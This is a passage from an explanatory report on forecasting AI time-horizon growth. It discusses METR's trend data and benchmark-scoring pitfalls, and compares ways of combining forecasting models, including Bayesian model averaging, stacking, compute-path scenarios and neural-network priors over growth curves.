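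This is the best result for any of the forecasts, and it favours a trend that sped up once over one that keeps speeding up. A mild further acceleration could still go undetected in 13 months of data. The scores also show no sign of the plateau in Ge and colleagues' second model or of the slowdown forecast in *METR Time Horizons*. However, September 2026 is only two months after the plateau was due to become visible, and the slowdown forecast runs through 2027.

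Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in ECI, so a rise of 15 points a year implies a doubling time of four months. This agrees well with METR's recent measurements, but the two aren't independent confirmations of exponential growth. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the straight ECI line and the steep horizon curve show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. Horizons would grow superexponentially only if the ECI slope were rising.

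### Shared errors and saturated tasks

The slow forecasts all failed because progress sped up around 2024, so any trend fitted to a much longer history was too low for 2025 and 2026. Counting METR's line and Ge and colleagues' two models as three separate failures would overstate the evidence, particularly since all three failed on Opus 4.6. Forecasters can learn from this to give recent data more weight, but one change in the trend doesn't show how often such changes happen.

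The strongest systems' measured horizons also share errors, because METR relied on estimated human times for most of its longest tasks. If those estimates are too long, the horizons of all these systems are too high. In an extreme case, the error might double the horizon of Opus 4.6 and leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged. Correcting it would lengthen the doubling time between them from 97 days to about 134. That is still much faster than the seven-month trend, so that trend fails either way, but the exact rate of recent growth depends on the estimates.

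Revising a benchmark can also change whether a past forecast looks accurate. METR's new task suite raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered those of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. These changes steepened the trend, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A forecast of 170 minutes for GPT-5 would have been too high on the original tasks and too low on the revised ones. Forecasters should therefore state which version of a benchmark will be used to score the forecast.

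Whether a forecast looks right also depends on the measure used. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, slightly below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At the end of 2025, a forecast of a plateau would have looked right on the 80% horizon but wrong on the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 later had an 80% horizon of roughly an hour.

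*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR's intervals are too wide to show trends over short periods. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. METR replies in part that errors are correlated across systems, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. The objection still applies to forecasts a few months ahead, where the forecasting models often differ by much less than a factor of two.

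METR warned about horizon estimates above 16 hours when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When a system succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the data show that its horizon is long but not how long. Such a result can refute a forecast that horizons will plateau at three hours, but it can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. Many exponential and superexponential forecasts differ by that much.

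Scoring forecasts against a result of "more than 16 hours" also favours the highest forecast. Suppose one forecaster predicts 24 hours and another predicts 96, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. They assign probabilities of 72% and 99.5% to that result, for log scores of −0.33 and −0.005. The second forecaster scores better even if the true horizon is 24 hours. With an exact measurement of 24 hours, the first would have scored −0.9 and the second −2.9. Each further system above the 16-hour limit would add to the second forecaster's lead, however exaggerated the forecast was.

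Longer tasks can remove this bias if METR tests some of the same AI systems on both the old and the new suites. Those systems' results would make it possible to convert one scale to the other and still score forecasts made on the old tasks. Without them, a jump between suites could come from a change in task difficulty, better AI systems, or both.

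## From model comparison to forecast: selecting, averaging and conditioning

A model comparison produces odds, weights or scores, which a forecaster has to turn into a forecast. The forecaster can use the leading model alone, mix the models' forecasts, or give a separate forecast for each path that an uncertain input such as compute might take.

### Selecting one model

Selecting a single model is reasonable when the models make similar forecasts for the date in question, or when one is much better supported than the others. Otherwise, it hides uncertainty. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, warn that selection can be unstable and waste information.

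A forecaster can estimate the probability that the leading model predicts better than its rival from the size of its lead and the standard error of that lead, as *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* explains. With a lead of 6 points and a standard error of 6.3, as in the earlier illustration for Moss's growth curves, the normal approximation gives 83%. A forecaster who always selected the leader in such cases would pick the worse predictor about one time in six. The 83% is not the probability that the leading model is true.

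Researchers sometimes compute model probabilities and then ignore them. In the study of the US economy that Oelrich and colleagues re-examined, one variant had a posterior probability of 0.99, yet the original researchers used the base model for the rest of their paper without explaining why. They may have had a good reason, but readers couldn't tell what role the probabilities played.

### Bayesian model averaging

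Bayesian model averaging mixes the models' forecasts, using posterior model probabilities as weights:

combined forecast = w₁ × forecast₁ + w₂ × forecast₂ + …

Each forecast here is a full probability distribution. If a model with a weight of 0.6 gives an event a 10% chance and one with a weight of 0.4 gives it a 50% chance, the combined chance is 26%. Yao and colleagues note that this averaging is optimal if the priors are correct, meaning that models and constants are actually drawn with the probabilities the forecaster assigned.

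The method also assumes that exactly one of the listed models generated the data, as *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) emphasizes. The weights express uncertainty about which one did. As data accumulate, the weights almost always concentrate on one model, so averaging eventually amounts to selecting that model.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models are bell curves of the same width centred on 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8, so none is correct. With equal priors, the odds for the model centred on 3 over the one centred on 4 are

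odds = exp(n × (3.5 − sample mean))

where n is the number of observations. If the sample mean is exactly 3.4, the model centred on 3 has a weight of 82% after 15 observations and 99.3% after 50. But the sample mean varies. In about 8% of datasets with 50 observations it is 3.6 or more, and the model centred on 4 then gets at least 99.3%.

More data would correct that mistake but wouldn't make any of the candidates true. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, similarly notes that a larger dataset reduces the influence of a single model's parameter prior but generally doesn't repair a model of the wrong form.

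The weights also depend on how many similar models the forecaster lists. In the bell-curve example, adding a second copy of the model centred on 4 doubles that model's prior odds if every entry gets an equal prior. The same could easily happen with growth curves. Equal priors on Moss's linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating curves would give 25% to exponential growth and 50% to the two curves that bent upwards when he fitted them, even if nobody believed that superexponential growth was twice as likely. Yao and colleagues mention "dilution" priors, which give less weight to models that resemble one another. A simple version divides the prior among types of growth first, and then among the curves of each type.

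### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights directly, by asking which mixture of the models would have predicted the held-out data best. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, the forecaster finds the weights that maximize

sum over observations of log(w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability the first model assigns to an observation after being fitted to all the other observations. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

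Stacking scores the mixture as a whole, so models that err in opposite directions can partly offset each other, and several can keep their weight however much data arrives. In the bell-curve example with unlimited data, the best mixture gives about 62% of the weight to the model centred on 3 and 38% to the one centred on 4. Compared with the true distribution, this mixture loses about 0.011 points of log score per observation, while the best single model loses 0.08.

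The 62% can't be the probability that the data come from a bell curve centred on 3, since that probability is zero. Another example from Yao and colleagues also shows that a model's weight isn't the probability that it is true. They combined eight models of whether households in Bangladesh switch to a safer well. A simple model received a weight of 9% even though it was a special case of the more flexible model with the largest weight. The flexible model implied that, at very short distances, people became less likely to switch as the safe well got farther away. Mixing in the simple model slightly reduced this implausible dip.

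Conversely, a good model can get no weight because its predictions add nothing to the mixture. A reply in the forum thread *Question on model stacking* contrasts this with Bayesian model averaging, which gives similar weights to models that perform similarly. *I am the supercargo* (2018), a blog post by one of the inventors of this form of stacking, warns against interpreting the stacking weights as posterior model probabilities.

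Yao and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data that depended on 15 variables. When each candidate model used only one, so that all were wrong, stacking predicted best at nearly every sample size. When the candidates included the true model, most methods found it given enough data. Bayesian model averaging didn't, because the parameter priors penalized the larger models too heavily.

These results favour stacking, but forecasters of AI progress have much less data. Yao and colleagues found that leave-one-out estimates were poor when there were fewer than five observations per fitted constant. A saturating curve with four constants, plus one for the scatter between AI systems, would therefore need at least 25 systems.

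Stacking can produce more extreme weights than averaging in small samples. Suppose a forecaster uses only the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to weight METR's seven-month trend against its 89-day trend. With even prior odds, the Bayes factor of 3.4 calculated earlier gives the 89-day trend a posterior probability of 77%. Stacking gives it a weight of 100%, because with a single outcome the best mixture puts all its weight on the model that gave that outcome the higher probability.

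A less extreme alternative, Yao and colleagues' pseudo-BMA+, turns leave-one-out scores into weights while allowing for chance variation in the scores. It repeatedly reweights the observations at random, recalculates each model's total score, exponentiates the totals to get weights, and averages the weights. With a lead of 6 points and a standard error of 6.3, the leading model gets about 82% of the weight, compared with 99.8% from exponentiating the lead once. Yao and colleagues found that pseudo-BMA+ predicted less well than stacking, but it is a reasonable choice when there are too few data to determine stacking weights.

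Stacking weights for a forecast of later AI systems should come from backtests, preferably ones that predict about as far ahead as the forecast does, and not from individual task results. Yao and colleagues mention that economists had already combined time-series models this way, using the log scores of their forecasts. METR's data allow only a few such tests, so the choice between growth curves still depends mostly on their prior odds.

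### Weights and a crossing date

Moss's forecasts show how much those prior odds matter. He estimated when AI systems would reach a 50% time horizon of 125 years, a threshold he links to the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated coding. The mean date was July 2032 for the linear curve (95% interval June 2031 to October 2033) and December 2029 for the quadratic curve (July 2028 to March 2032).

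The linear and quadratic curves' mean dates are 31 months apart. Giving the quadratic curve a 5% weight and the linear curve the rest would make the average date about seven weeks earlier than the linear curve's July 2032. A 50% weight would make it more than 15 months earlier, at about the start of April 2031. The power-law curve's mean date is June 2030, only six months after the quadratic's, so shifting weight between those two hardly changes the average.

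The average date is a poor summary even with only two curves. Under equal weights, it falls in the first half of 2031, but the crossing has only about a 5% chance of happening then. Most of the probability lies earlier, from the quadratic curve, or later, from the linear one. A related problem, raised by Clarke and Yao, is that it is unclear what the average of two incompatible models describes physically.

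The saturating curve makes a mean date useless. It almost never reaches 125 years, so its average crossing date is infinite or extremely remote, and giving it any weight distorts the mixture's average in the same way. Even if the forecaster arbitrarily entered the year 2500 for that curve, a 10% weight would delay the average by about 47 years. Leaving the curve out of the average would give it zero weight without telling the reader.

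The probability of crossing by a given year avoids both problems. The next table approximates each curve's uncertainty with a skewed bell-shaped distribution that matches Moss's mean and interval, and treats the saturating curve as never crossing.

| By the end of | Linear alone | Quadratic alone | 95% linear, 5% quadratic | 50% each | 40% each, 20% saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | under 1% | 87% | 4% | 44% | 35% |
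| 2031 | 18% | 97% | 22% | 57% | 46% |
| 2032 | 79% | 99% | 80% | 89% | 71% |

A 5% weight on the quadratic curve hardly affects the probability for 2032, but it accounts for nearly all of the probability for 2030. Even a small weight therefore matters to someone worried about early arrival. The median date remains usable as long as well over half the weight is on curves that cross the threshold. It is about August 2031 with equal weights on the linear and quadratic curves, and about the end of February 2032 when the saturating curve has 20% of the weight.

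Moss warns that all his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human completion times as known exactly. With wider intervals, the probabilities for each curve alone would be less extreme.

### Forecasts by compute path

Averaging is less useful when the models' forecasts differ only if an input changes, as with the trend and compute equations. Instead of averaging them into a single date, the forecaster can forecast compute separately and state the result for each compute path.

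Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by multiplying future compute growth by OpenAI's past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. They project a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029 if compute continues on its trend, and in 2033 if it follows OpenAI's own projection. At 80% reliability, the slower compute path delays the one-month horizon by seven years. They call the slowdown scenario primarily illustrative and offer a web app in which users can enter another compute path in dollars or in units of computation.

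Harder milestones suffer longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to take place after compute growth slows. For example, suppose that the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, that it doubles every four months, and that compute growth halves at the start of 2028. The compute equation then gives these dates:

| 50% time horizon | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves in 2028 |
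|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | May 2027 |
| One working year | July 2028 | February 2029 |
| 125 working years | November 2030 | September 2033 |

On these assumptions, the choice of model does not affect when the one-month milestone arrives, because it arrives before compute growth slows. This differs from the result of Whitfill and colleagues because the starting horizon is longer and the growth faster than in their data. A forecaster should update the starting horizon and growth rate before debating which equation to use.

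If the compute equation is right, the slowdown delays the 125-year milestone by nearly three years. A date trend gives November 2030 with or without the slowdown. The later date therefore requires both a slowdown and a correct compute equation. A forecaster who gives a slowdown a 60% chance and, independently, the compute equation a 70% chance should put 42% on the later date and 58% on the earlier one, before adding the uncertainty around each. Publishing the 60% and the 70% separately lets readers replace either figure. For example, someone with new evidence about data centre spending can revise the first without reconsidering how compute affects AI systems.

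The list of paths should also cover futures that the equation excludes, such as a software-only singularity. A forecaster who gives that future a 10% chance needs a separate forecast for it, because no compute path in the equation can represent it.

The compute paths may depend on the results. If slow growth in horizons discourages investors, compute growth will slow too, and the forecaster will have to assign joint probabilities to compute growth and horizons.

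### Priors over whole curves

Choosing among four growth curves is artificial, since real progress could follow a shape between them or change direction more than once. Yao and colleagues would ideally replace the separate models with a larger one that contains them all, but it is hard to write a sensible prior for that model and do the calculations.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, take this approach to scaling laws. They express their prior as a program that generates random curves. A neural network then learns to forecast those curves, in four steps:

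1. The program draws a complete curve, adds noise, and divides it at a cut-off.
2. The network receives the points before the cut-off and gives a probability distribution for each later point.
3. Training adjusts the network to raise the log score of those predictions. (Lee and colleagues also score its predictions of the points before the cut-off.)
4. After training on 1.6 million artificial curves, the network receives the start of a real curve and forecasts the rest in one pass.

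Forecasts that match the exact Bayesian answer under that prior score best over all the artificial curves. A well-trained network therefore approximates Bayesian model averaging over an unlimited number of curves without calculating a marginal likelihood.

The program draws from three families of curve that describe how an AI system's error or loss changes as the scale of training grows. In the first, performance improves smoothly. In the second, the improvement has one to three breaks, and the curve takes a new shape after each. The third covers "double descent", in which error falls, rises for a while and then falls again. The falling segments use the shifted power law and the S-shaped curve that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared.

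Lee and colleagues tested the network on the withheld ends of real curves. The next table compares its results with the best rival result in each column, so the rival method may differ between columns. The error is the root-mean-square error in natural logarithms, so 0.03 is a miss of about 3%. The log score is the average per withheld point.

| Real curves | Error, network | Error, best rival | Log score, network | Log score, best rival |
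|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72 curves) | 0.028 | 0.041 | 3.33 | 3.02 |
| Language tasks (44) | 0.019 | 0.022 | 2.77 | 2.53 |
| Large language-model collection (192) | 0.027 | 0.029 | 2.79 | 2.80 |
| Double descent (16) | 0.034 | 0.047 | 2.57 | 1.32 |

The network had the lowest average error on all four groups. Its largest advantage was on double descent, where a power law can't describe the rise in error. A more flexible model could follow the rise but tended to predict that it would continue indefinitely, whereas the network had learned from its prior that such rises end.

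The language results are weaker than the average suggests, because on three of the four sets of curves an ordinary fit of the S-shaped curve had a lower error than the network. Lee and colleagues suspect that these curves are so simple that allowing for complicated shapes made the network less accurate. A further test supports this explanation, since adding rising segments to the prior lowered the error on double descent from 0.051 to 0.033 but raised it on language tasks from 0.015 to 0.019. A broad prior over curves therefore has a drawback, as does a broad prior on a single constant.

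The held-out tests may also overstate the method's performance somewhat. Lee and colleagues adjusted the prior by eye until its curves resembled real ones from various domains. If some of those real curves were also used as test curves, the tests weren't fully independent of the prior.

Applying this method to time horizons raises a more serious problem. In training, Lee and colleagues never placed the cut-off before a break that interrupts a steady improvement, because they thought such breaks were too hard to predict and that allowing for them would make every forecast excessively uncertain. The network therefore forecasts that a smoothly improving curve will stay on its current course. The speed-up in AI progress around 2024 was such a break, and a plateau would be another.

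Most of the real curves also show performance against the amount of training data, with no release dates. A forecaster could write a similar program for time horizons, with breaks at random dates and random changes in growth rate, and keep the breaks that come after the cut-off. The forecasts would be wider, but they would include the possibility that matters most, which is that the trend breaks after the cut-off. Testing them would be harder because frontier AI has only one history, while Lee and colleagues had hundreds of curves. Nagy and colleagues' records of technology costs could provide a rough test of how often long trends break, though AI progress may differ.

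### What a published forecast should report

A reader can't interpret a forecast based on several models without knowing the models' prior odds. Forecasters should give these odds for each type of growth as well as for each curve, because many similar curves can together give one type of growth a high prior. They should also explain what the odds mean. Clarke and Yao point out that when the true process isn't among the models, a prior can't simply represent belief about which model is true. It can still represent how well the forecaster expects each model to predict.

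Parameter priors are easier to judge as forecasts than as standard deviations. "The curvature has a standard deviation of 0.1" means little to most readers, but they can dispute "before seeing the data, the model typically allows for 2031 horizons four times as long as the straight trend predicts, or a quarter as long." A forecaster who uses posterior model probabilities should recalculate them with parameter priors half as wide and twice as wide.

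The forecaster can show sensitivity to the prior odds by adding one line, similar to a row of the crossing-date table, and can also give the weight at which a decision would change. For example, a reader who would act on a 25% chance of reaching a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 would need to put at least 29% on the quadratic curve, with the rest on the linear one. Deciding whether 29% is too high is easier than choosing an exact weight.

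For held-out scores, the forecaster should state what was withheld (single task results, whole task families, AI systems or everything after a date), how many independent cases that left, and whether the test used the actual later values of inputs such as compute. *Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) lists checking a single model's calibration as a use of cross-validation separate from comparing models. This check is worth reporting too, because the best of the models compared may still give intervals that are much too narrow.

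A forecast should be reported alongside how far ahead its model was tested. Epoch AI judged its growth curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead, while a forecast made in October 2026 for the end of 2031 covers more than five years. If the doubling time is four months, those tests covered up to 1.5 doublings and the forecast covers almost 16.
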